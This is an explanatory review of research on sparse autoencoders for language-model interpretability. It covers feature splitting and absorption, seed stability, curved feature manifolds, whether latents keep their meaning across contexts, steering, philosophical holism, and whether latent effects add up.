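In a real model, the latents change with the size of the dictionary, which is the first sign that they may not be the right units. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One was more active on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it was active on base64 strings that decode to readable text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco latent became two latents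 in the next larger dictionary and eleven in the largest.

Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent, giving a useful summary of the full set. The choice of size would then matter less than it seems, because small and large dictionaries could both be accurate at different levels of detail.

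Splitting can be harmless if the pieces are easy to recognise. In one SAE, for example, a latent for words starting with L had split into one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter, and anyone who wants the general property can use both. But Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split between dictionaries of different sizes, so the dictionaries don't form a simple tree from general to specific.

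### A general latent with holes in it

A split can also leave a latent that looks general but has exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, an openly available model, had latents for the first letter of a word. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

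To find out where the first-letter information had gone, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples. The "short" latent pointed only slightly along the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main latent did. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it added about the same amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's score for the letter S. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the "short" latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

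They reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they made one feature depend on another, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. The general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's general latent switched off whenever the specific feature was active, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions. This change cuts the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy, so the training objective favours it.

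Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Many concepts in language contain other concepts (every poodle is a dog, and every dog is an animal), so the problem probably extends well beyond spelling.

Absorption is easy to miss because labelling starts from texts on which a latent is active, and those texts can all fit the description even when the latent has exceptions. To find the exceptions, a researcher needs labelled examples of the concept and has to look for those on which the latent is inactive. A latent used to detect deception, for example, could miss some cases because of absorption. Absorption also complicates any test of stable meaning. The "starts with S" latent has odd exceptions, but the probe direction worked on "short" too. The irregularity may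 therefore come from the SAE, and the network's own feature could still be regular.

### No dictionary size gave complete and indivisible units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether SAEs find an ideal set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity separately, mostly on SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small.

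SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is missing features by adding latents from a larger one. If an added latent makes the reconstructed activations more accurate, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it makes them less accurate, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. The new latent can then replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

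In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve it. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was much less accurate on the tokens that activated it. The smaller SAE therefore omitted some features rather than only blurring them, which is a problem for the idea that a small dictionary gives a fair summary.

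Larger dictionaries seemed to have the opposite fault. Some of their latents resembled several latents from the smaller SAE at once. For example, a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break these latents into pieces, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a larger SAE's latents. It described 49,152 latents using a shared set of 2,304 pieces, with about four pieces for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

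The pieces carried information about the latents. A language model given only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The pieces also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This is good evidence that the large dictionary's latents aren't atomic, but weaker evidence that the network builds Einstein out of "scientist" and "German". The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so each latent may also contain something specific to it. And a meta-SAE, like an SAE, is trained to find sparse descriptions, whether or not the network uses the pieces. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for steering a model but awkward for anyone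 who wants to list a network's parts, because the list will depend on its intended use.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Two SAEs of the same size trained on the same data can still differ, because training starts from random weights. In a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents.

Agreement between seeds is useful to measure because no one has a list of a language model's true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if two runs find different latents, they can't both have found the true ones. But two runs can also agree because they make the same mistake. Absorption is an obvious candidate for such a mistake, because it lowers the loss for every seed.

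*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. It counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

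The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often. The instability is therefore less of a problem for explaining most of what a model does, although a rare behaviour could still depend on a rarely active latent.

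Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents together occupied a part of activation space that recurred across runs, even though the individual latents did not. They showed how this can happen with an artificial example of 80 features with unrelated directions and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Every SAE also placed latents in the plane, but their directions within it were largely arbitrary, so a given latent there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

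In GPT-2 the shared region is much less compact than a plane. By one measure, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The artificial example therefore shows only that the explanation is possible, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

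Training an SAE on more data makes its latents more stable, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. The small-data SAEs already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have settled. Looser matches can be badly misleading. One latent for medical topics was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

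In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since crowded parts offer many similar directions to choose from. They measured how close each latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one would be the more crowded about 82% of the time.

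Crowded latents have many nearby directions to match by accident, which could make them seem stable, but their matches appear to be real. Lim and colleagues found that latents matched between seeds were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest latent had almost no correlation. They guess that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run finds, and that isolated latents are more often accidents of the starting weights. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the shared regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because latents can be confined to a region with many dimensions and still be far apart. However, all of Lim and colleagues' SAEs saw the data in the same order, which probably made them more alike.

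Stability is also a better check than a convincing label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labelling could give the latents high scores even though the model had learned nothing, but very few of those latents recurred across seeds.

The most stable SAEs aren't necessarily the best. Only 0.3% of latents were unstable with the L1 penalty, compared with about 10% under the main TopK setting. But L1 is the rule that favours combined latents in both rows of the language-and-topic table, so SAEs trained with it could be learning the same wrong units each time.

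### Circles and curved surfaces

So far we have described a feature as one direction with a single strength, but some features may need more than one number to describe them. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and others that a group of GPT-2 latents forms a cycle when it reconstructs the activations for the days of the week.

Suppose a network stores the days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with each day about 51 degrees after the one before. Moving forward three days is then a turn of about 154 degrees, whatever the starting day. An SAE could represent the circle with seven latents, one per day, and reconstruct every activation exactly. Each latent would have a clear label, but the labels alone wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or that moving forward is a turn. Someone who worked only from the labels would need a table with 49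 entries, one for each combination of starting day and number of days from zero to six. The table would give the right answers, but it would be a wrong description of the network's method if the network gets those answers by turning the activation around the circle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds many manifolds of this kind (curves or surfaces, possibly with many dimensions) in a language model and shows that they affect its behaviour. SAEs tend to tile these manifolds unevenly, with each latent covering a small range of values. Some stretches have more latents than they need, each for a very narrow range, while in others several latents cover the same values. To see a whole manifold, researchers have to group the latents afterwards or search for manifolds directly.

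Curved features could explain some of the other failures. A larger dictionary can always cut a curve into smaller pieces, so splitting might never stop. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 and suggested that there may be no correct number of features to find. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could also divide the same curve at different points, and so learn different latents.

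It is unclear how much of a language model works this way. Where it does, the natural unit is the whole curve, and the position along the curve gives the unit's meaning on a given input. Such a unit is more like a program variable that can take many values than a label that is either present or absent. A "Tuesday" latent could still be useful for detecting Tuesdays, but it would be one value of the variable. Combining it with "three days later" would require a rotation, which no sum of fixed latent effects can reproduce for every starting day.

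## Testing whether a feature means the same in every context

Even an imperfect list of latents could help explain a network if each latent keeps its meaning when the surrounding text changes. To check this, researchers can keep a word fixed, change the text around it and see which latents stay active on the word. They can also remove or strengthen one latent in many texts and see whether the output changes the same way each time.

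### The union test

If latents work like a list of properties, adding a property should add latents and remove none. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should be the union of those for a shovel and those for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, starting with artificial data to see whether an SAE could behave this way at all.

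They generated 50-dimensional activations from 10, 50 or 100 known features, whose directions were as close to perpendicular to each other as they could make them. Each feature was active 20% of the time, independently of the others, and each activation was the sum of the active features' directions. After training SAEs on these activations, they gave the SAEs two features separately and then together. If the first feature activates latents 1 and 2 and the second activates latent 3, the pair should activate only latents 1, 2 and 3.

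The overlap between the expected and actual sets was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The worst results came from dictionaries with too few latents, which tended to miss expected latents rather than add unexpected ones. SAEs that were wide enough also did well in a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, and in one that took its directions from an SAE for a real model.

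So nothing about SAEs in general prevents the union from holding. But independent features are a favourable case, because absorption appears when one feature depends on another, and words in real text depend heavily on each other.

### Two hundred nouns with up to five adjectives

For the real test, Bolik and colleagues put each of 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added compatible adjectives in front of it, one at a time. The adjectives mostly described things like colour, size and condition. The researchers recorded only the latents active on the noun itself. The lost-latent rate after k adjectives is

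R_k = |S₀ \ S_k| / |S₀|

Here S₀ is the set of latents active on the noun alone, and S_k is the set active on it after k adjectives. S₀ \ S_k contains the latents that are in S₀ but missing from S_k, and the vertical bars mean the number of latents in a set. Suppose that "shovel" alone activates ten latents:

| Phrase | Latents active on "shovel" | Originals still active | Lost-latent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
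| shovel | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| yellow shovel | 12 | 6 | 40% |
| old yellow shovel | 13 | 5 | 50% |

The six new latents in the second row don't affect the rate, because the union allows additions. A perfect union would give 0% in every row.

Bolik and colleagues tested eight models, including five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The measured rates were typically between 20% and 60%. The rate tended to rise with depth, levelling off at around 50% for a single adjective. Increasing the number of adjectives to five added roughly another 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually removed the most latents. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it turns a bare noun into a description, which further adjectives change less.

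Some of the lost latents may have depended more on grammar than on the meaning of "shovel". In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a", but in the longer phrases an adjective comes between them. Repeating the test with a filler word in place of the adjective would help separate the effects of grammar and meaning.

The result for GPT-2 Small also means little, because its SAEs were TopK. These fix the number of active latents, so each new latent replaces an old one and the union is impossible. But SAEs without that limit lost latents at broadly similar rates.

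The rate also counts every lost latent equally, whether it slipped from just above its threshold to just below it or dropped from its maximum to zero. Losing 40% of the latents could therefore mean losing much less than 40% of what the network represents about the noun.

### Why the latents disappear

The network might have used the missing information in an earlier layer and then stopped representing it. To check this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where a latent was lost and applied it to the residual stream at every earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, roughly 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the same phrase, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 40% across all layers. Earlier use accounts for many of the losses but leaves a large share unexplained. The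 measurements are also uncertain, because an SAE trained on one layer may be unreliable on another.

They also looked at each lost latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before setting low values to zero. If this number is close to zero, the latent's pattern is weak or absent. If it is strongly negative, the activation points away from the pattern, as it might if the network were cancelling it. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, nearly all were negative, so the mechanism may differ between models.

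Interference is another possible cause. The directions for "yellow" and "shovel" overlap slightly, so adding one could push a latent for the other below its threshold even though the information is still in the network. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of SAE directions to the noun's activation, scaled to the same length as the activation. In Gemma, mixtures with positive strengths removed about as many latents as real adjectives did in some layers, mainly the early and middle ones, whereas the real losses grew with depth. The simulation also gave very different results across models whose real losses were similar. Interference probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

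In absorption, a more specific latent would instead take over from the general "shovel" latent. Gemma's SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that small groups of latents can rebuild the activation without the rest of the dictionary. This encourages general latents and reduces absorption. They still showed much the same trends as the other SAEs, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. But none of the other models' SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, so the comparison changes the model as well as the type of SAE.

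The union test also assumes that an adjective leaves the noun's meaning alone, which is often false. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a toy lion, which is soft and cuddly rather than ferocious. A network that represents "toy lion" correctly should switch off a latent for ferocity. Colour adjectives mostly do leave the noun's meaning alone, but a broken shovel is no longer much use for digging, and a small elephant is still a large animal. The lost-latent rate counts correct adjustments and mistakes in the same way. To tell them apart, someone would have to decide in advance which latents should stay active when each adjective is added.

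That could be difficult, because the sets of active latents don't closely match the properties people think of. When Bolik and colleagues grouped words by how many latents they shared, the groups resembled human categories such as birds, but usually a little less closely than groups based on the raw activations did. People also consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds, but the number of latents a word shared with its category had almost no relation to these judgements.

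### Latents that share a meaning

A latent can also stay active but change meaning depending on which other latents are active with it. In a project from a summer 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that were often active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Two independent latents should be active together at a rate equal to the product of their separate rates. Many pairs were active together less often than that, and some much more often.

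One group of latents in Gemma was active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central latent was active in every case, and others distinguished the kinds of amount, including one for "some of" and one for "all of". Phrases in between activated both, with the "some of" latent stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger for "almost all of". This pattern could have been predicted from the two latents' separate meanings, so the shared meaning is harmless here.

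A group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week was harder to interpret. Seven latents each stood for one day. An eighth looked like a second "Tuesday" latent when studied on its own, but in combination with the others it marked any day of the week whose token had no leading space. "Friday" without a leading space therefore activated both the Friday latent and the supposed Tuesday latent. A researcher who labelled the eighth latent from its strongest examples would have got its role wrong.

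Other groups seemed to reflect ambiguity. The word "how" activated one latent in questions and another in phrases such as "how difficult this is". Both latents were partly active in fragments such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about which reading is right.

They found that most latents in these groups could still be understood individually, and that the groups became smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. They take this to mean that finer latents act more independently. The trend is encouraging, but wide dictionaries may just be giving combinations such as "Friday without a space" their own latents, which wouldn't bring the latents any closer to the network's own units.

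### The direction of a latent's effect

Hoang and colleagues tested a latent's effects, rather than what activates it, by removing the same latent in up to 64 contexts and comparing the changes in output. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. For each context, they ran the later layers twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation and once on the reconstruction without the latent. They then subtracted one set of output scores from the other to get the change for each token in the vocabulary.

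They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely these lists point in the same direction. If removing a latent lowers only the score for "France" in two contexts, the cosine between the two lists is 1. If it lowers only the score for "apple" in one context and only the score for "car" in another, the cosine is 0. If it lowers only one word's score in one context and raises only that word's score in the other, the cosine is −1. A latent with one consistent effect should have an average cosine close to 1 over all pairs of contexts.

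One set of latents was active on nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. Counting a latent once for each task, only three of the 239 had effects in a single direction. The latents still mattered to the model's performance. On one task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

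This doesn't necessarily count against stable meaning, because a copying latent has to favour a different word whenever the word to copy changes.

The results for factual latents are harder to explain away. Hoang and colleagues selected latents involved in recalling which country a city is in and kept those with at least eight usable contexts. Single-direction effects were just as rare:

| Type of SAE | Latents tested | Effects in one direction | Effects confined to a few directions |
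|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Hoang and colleagues explain that removing a "France" latent might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. The last column suggests that some of this variation is orderly, though most latents showed no clear pattern.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The selection method picked 12,900 latents from the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, which seems too many for all of them to be closely tied to countries. The comparison also covers the whole vocabulary, so a latent could have a reliable effect on "France" and still score poorly because of small, erratic changes to thousands of other words. Finally, the experiments used one layer of one fairly small model.

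Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons' outputs mean roughly the same across layers doesn't conflict with these results, because their lens averages over prompts.

### The size of a latent's effect

A latent that always pushes in the same direction may still push strongly on one token and negligibly on another. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed each latent tested at several tokens and measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variation in the results, more than the choice of latent, the choice of SAE and their interaction combined. The latent's activation strength and the token's position in the text explained almost none of this.

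Researchers usually report a latent's effect at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. For Gemma-2-2B, the most active token matched between any two of the SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. Researchers using different SAEs could therefore report different effects for essentially the same latent because they measured it at different tokens.

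When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, their results agreed much more closely. The share of variation due to latents behaving differently in different SAEs fell from 7.6% to about zero in Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B. Noël had concluded in an earlier draft that causal importance was not a property of a latent at all, but withdrew this after the better-controlled measurements. The effect of a latent at a particular token seems to be fairly reproducible, at least among latents that are active at the same tokens in all six SAEs. A single number for a latent's importance is much less meaningful, and Noël suggests a distribution over tokens may be better.

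### Steering the same latent on different prompts

Removing a latent changes only texts in which it is already active, but steering can test it on unrelated texts, and the results are sometimes consistent. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find a latent for Portuguese. Some found one that switched the model's answers to fluent Portuguese on requests as different as a multiplication, a four-line poem and an explanation of gravity. Others chose latents whose activity was also correlated with Portuguese, but steering with these produced no Portuguese on any of the six test prompts. Both kinds of latent would seem to be about Portuguese if judged only by the texts that activate them.

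Language may be an unusually easy case for this test, because a model can write almost any answer in Portuguese. It is not obvious what effect a tennis latent should have on a recipe. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that steering with a latent labelled as tennis produced text about other sports. Either the latent's effect was broader than the inputs that activate it, or the label was too narrow.

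A latent's effect also depends on the strength of steering. The same study used a latent for the health effects of coffee, which worked well at strength 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were statements such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. With moderate steering it sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and with stronger steering the statements disappeared. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar latent replaced such statements with a collective "we".

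It isn't clear how often a latent's meaning changes in this way. Only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in that model and found no further clean cases, because steering strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text. Standard checks for loops and unusual length missed much of this damage. Steering also often pushes activations well beyond their normal range, so an odd effect at high strength may reveal little about what the latent does in ordinary use.

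Judging whether a feature's effects match across prompts is itself a source of error. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a language model to describe the effect of steering on several groups of prompts. At first the model tended to invent a separate explanation for each group, so the researchers had to instruct it to look for one dominant effect and score every group against it, while allowing that some groups might not show it.

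### Whether meaning belongs to parts at all

Philosophers who are holists about meaning would expect all these tests to give untidy results, because they think a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all of the other words in the language. On this view, "king" gets its meaning from its place in a web of words that includes "queen", "prince" and "crown", and no smaller part of the web contains that meaning by itself. Holism goes further than Frege's context principle, which ties a word's meaning only to the sentences it occurs in.

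Grindrod, a philosopher of language, thinks that language models embody a form of holism. The models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together, and a word's distance from other words matters more than its exact location. SAEs seem to challenge this view. If an SAE can rebuild the activation for "king" from latents such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader", perhaps the meaning of "king" is made of those parts and doesn't depend on its relations to other words.

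Grindrod first replies that parts which can rebuild something aren't necessarily parts of its meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical and could be reused to rebuild different words, but no strip would mean anything. Grindrod accepts that SAE latents are better than strips in that people can often say what the latents respond to. This gives the compositional view some support. He then asks whether the latents look like the basic parts of meanings.

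In a random sample of latents from Gemma-2-2B, Grindrod found labels such as air conditioning systems, roofing materials and a programming keyword. These are about as specific as ordinary words, or more so, and the largest dictionaries have more latents than a language model has tokens in its vocabulary. Four latents were noticeably active on the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, and the strongest was a latent for "grow" and its forms. Splitting a word's meaning into parts explains very little if one part already contains most of that meaning.

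Grindrod also draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose the meaning of "red" consists of "coloured" plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours. It is hard to see how anything could have the second part without being coloured, so the first part seems redundant. Latents make the puzzle worse because they vary in strength. The "royal" latent in "king" can be halved, but it isn't obvious what a half-royal king would be. Grindrod leaves the puzzle open.

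Grindrod concludes that latents are further points in the web, on the same level as words. This requires the web to have a countable number of points, yet between any two directions there is a third. He answers that there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", so the meanings are at least partly discrete even though the space is continuous. That seems right for this example, but "many of" and "almost all of" are meaningful and lie between "some of" and "all of". Grindrod allows for some continuous cases, such as "tall", but if curves and gradients are common in networks, there may be more exceptions than his picture can easily accommodate.

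A well-known problem for holism is that if every meaning depends on all the others, two speakers or models that differ anywhere seem to share no meanings. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that holists can't solve this by saying the meanings are still similar, because they have no sound notion of similarity. Two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod answers that a word has the same meaning in two models to the extent that the same words are nearest to it in both.

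Much of his case against treating latents as parts relies on faults in SAEs that a better tool might remove, such as absorption and overly specific latents. His standard is also stricter than a researcher needs. A latent for air conditioning systems is a poor candidate for a basic element of meaning, but it could still respond to the same thing and have the same kind of effect in every text.

A holist could reply that faulty tools don't fully explain the measurements. Some of a noun's latents stop being active when the neighbouring words change, and even a latent that stays active can have a different effect in each sentence. To know what such a latent means, one would have to know the rest of the text and how the network uses the latent, which is roughly what holism claims. But a large share of a noun's latents usually stay active when an adjective is added, and the Portuguese latent had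 the same effect on every kind of request, so the dependence on context is far from total.

It also matters whether a short rule can describe how a latent's effect varies across contexts. For example, a copying latent has a fixed meaning if it always raises the score of whichever word comes next in the pattern. If most latents follow rules like that, researchers can explain them one at a time, even if a word's meaning depends on the rest of the language. Comparing the directions of a latent's effects can't reveal such a rule, because the directions can be just as scattered for a latent that follows one perfectly as for a latent that follows none.

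## Testing whether the effects of several features add up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation by adding up the contributions of its active latents. If the latents' effects on the model's output also added up, researchers could measure each latent once and predict the result of any combination. Some methods already rely on this assumption. *MinShap* (2026), a framework for finding redundant features, treats SAE latents as approximately additive because SAEs learn sparse linear decompositions, though it allows for some leftover interactions.

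But the sum describes the activation at only one layer, and everything after that layer is nonlinear. Suppose two latents each add 1 to the input of a later neuron, which outputs ReLU(input − 1). The neuron outputs 1 if both latents are active and 0 otherwise. Neither latent affects the output without the other, even though their contributions add perfectly in the activation and their directions may be at right angles.

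The effects of several features would always add up if the rest of the network were affine, meaning that it only took weighted sums and added constants. No useful language model is like that, so researchers need to know how far the effects are from additive.

### Keeping and removing random subsets

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this separately for each prompt:

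1. Pick the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, giving each latent a 50% chance. Subtract the contributions of the others from the activation and leave everything else as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.
3. Run the later layers and record the behaviour as one number, such as how far the score of the correct verb form exceeds that of the wrong one.
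4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Use 256 of the results to fit a constant plus one fixed effect per latent, and test the fitted sum on the other 128.
6. Fit again with an extra term for each of the 120 pairs of latents, and see how much the predictions improve.

The main result is the SAE additivity residual, or SAR₁:

SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best sum ÷ variance of the behaviour across subsets

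A value of 0 means the single effects predict every combination exactly. A value of 1 means they do no better than always guessing the average. SAR₂ is the same measure with the pairs included.

Two features have only four subsets, so we can work this out by hand. The four numbers in the table are for keeping neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both. All four subsets are equally likely.

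| Type of response | Responses | Best sum | Variance | Squared error | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The interaction between two features is the response to both, minus the responses to each alone, plus the response to neither. It is 0 for the additive case, 1 for the AND and −2 for the exclusive-or. Squaring the interaction and then dividing by 16 gives the squared error in the table.

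The AND has a residual of only 1/3, even though neither feature does anything alone. With more features, even a decisive AND can have almost no effect on the measure. Suppose fourteen latents each add 1 to a score, while another two add 2 together but only when both are present. The best sum gives all sixteen latents an effect of 1, and SAR₁ is only about 0.06. A researcher relying on the sum would expect either member of the pair to raise the score by 1 on its own, when it would actually do nothing.

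### Small residuals, mostly from pairs

Ma and colleagues tested three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. In the main comparison, which used one layer per model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a plain sum typically explained more than 90% of the variation.

They also tried other layers and four smaller models, and the median residual was positive in all 57 settings. As a control, they replaced the behaviour with a linear readout of the activation, which must be additive. The residual was then at most about 10⁻¹³, so the fitting procedure does not create interactions where there are none.

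The sums often did worse in earlier layers, as one would expect when more nonlinear layers remain. At layer 8 of the Llama model, the median SAR₁ was 0.28 for recalling facts and 0.32 for comparing numbers. The median usually fell with depth, but for copying a name in Llama it rose from 0.20 at the earliest layer tested to 0.26 at the latest.

To test whether the low residuals were at least partly due to the latents themselves, Ma and colleagues replaced the sixteen contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same part of activation space and had the same total. The latents had lower residuals in all 18 comparisons, though the gap varied a lot. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures, but for comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were almost equal.

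This is decent evidence that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions, but it doesn't prove that they are the best units. The comparison may also overstate their advantage, because removing a mixture can push a latent to a negative strength or above its original strength, which never happens when researchers remove the latents themselves. These unusual activations could account for some of the extra nonlinearity.

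Adding interactions between pairs of features explained most of what the sums of single effects missed. Ma and colleagues ranked the test subsets by predicted response and compared this with the true ranking. The average match, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.9782 with single effects alone to 0.9959 with pairs added. Pairs improved the match in all 18 settings, and they helped more than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting more terms.

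In a comparison of six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, an SAE's reconstruction accuracy was almost no help in predicting how closely the sum of its features' separate effects would match their combined effect.

### What a low residual leaves open

Because the sum is refitted for every prompt, SAR₁ could be 0 on two prompts even if a latent raises the score by 1 on one and lowers it by 1 on the other. Low residuals are therefore compatible with Hoang and colleagues' finding that a latent's effects rarely point in the same direction across contexts.

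The test also covers only a few latents at once, all at one layer and one token, and holds everything else fixed. An average token can have many more than 16 active latents, and the residual tends to grow as the test includes more of them. On the number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, the residual rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with twenty.

How closely the effects add up also depends on how much of each latent the researchers remove. In eight of nine settings, the residual fell when they removed only half of each latent's contribution. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over small enough changes, so effects that add up under small edits may not add up under large ones.

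### When other parts make up for a missing one

All sixteen latents in this test are at the same place in the network, so removing one can't change the strength of another before they reach the later layers. If the parts are in different layers, removing an early one can change what the later ones do. Researchers have often seen later parts compensate for the loss, which they call self-repair. Removing a part on its own then makes it look less important than it is.

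The simplest case of effects that don't add up is an OR, in which either of two parts is enough to produce the answer. Ablating one part changes nothing, but ablating both removes the answer, so someone who tested each part separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Three of the 26, called name mover heads, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

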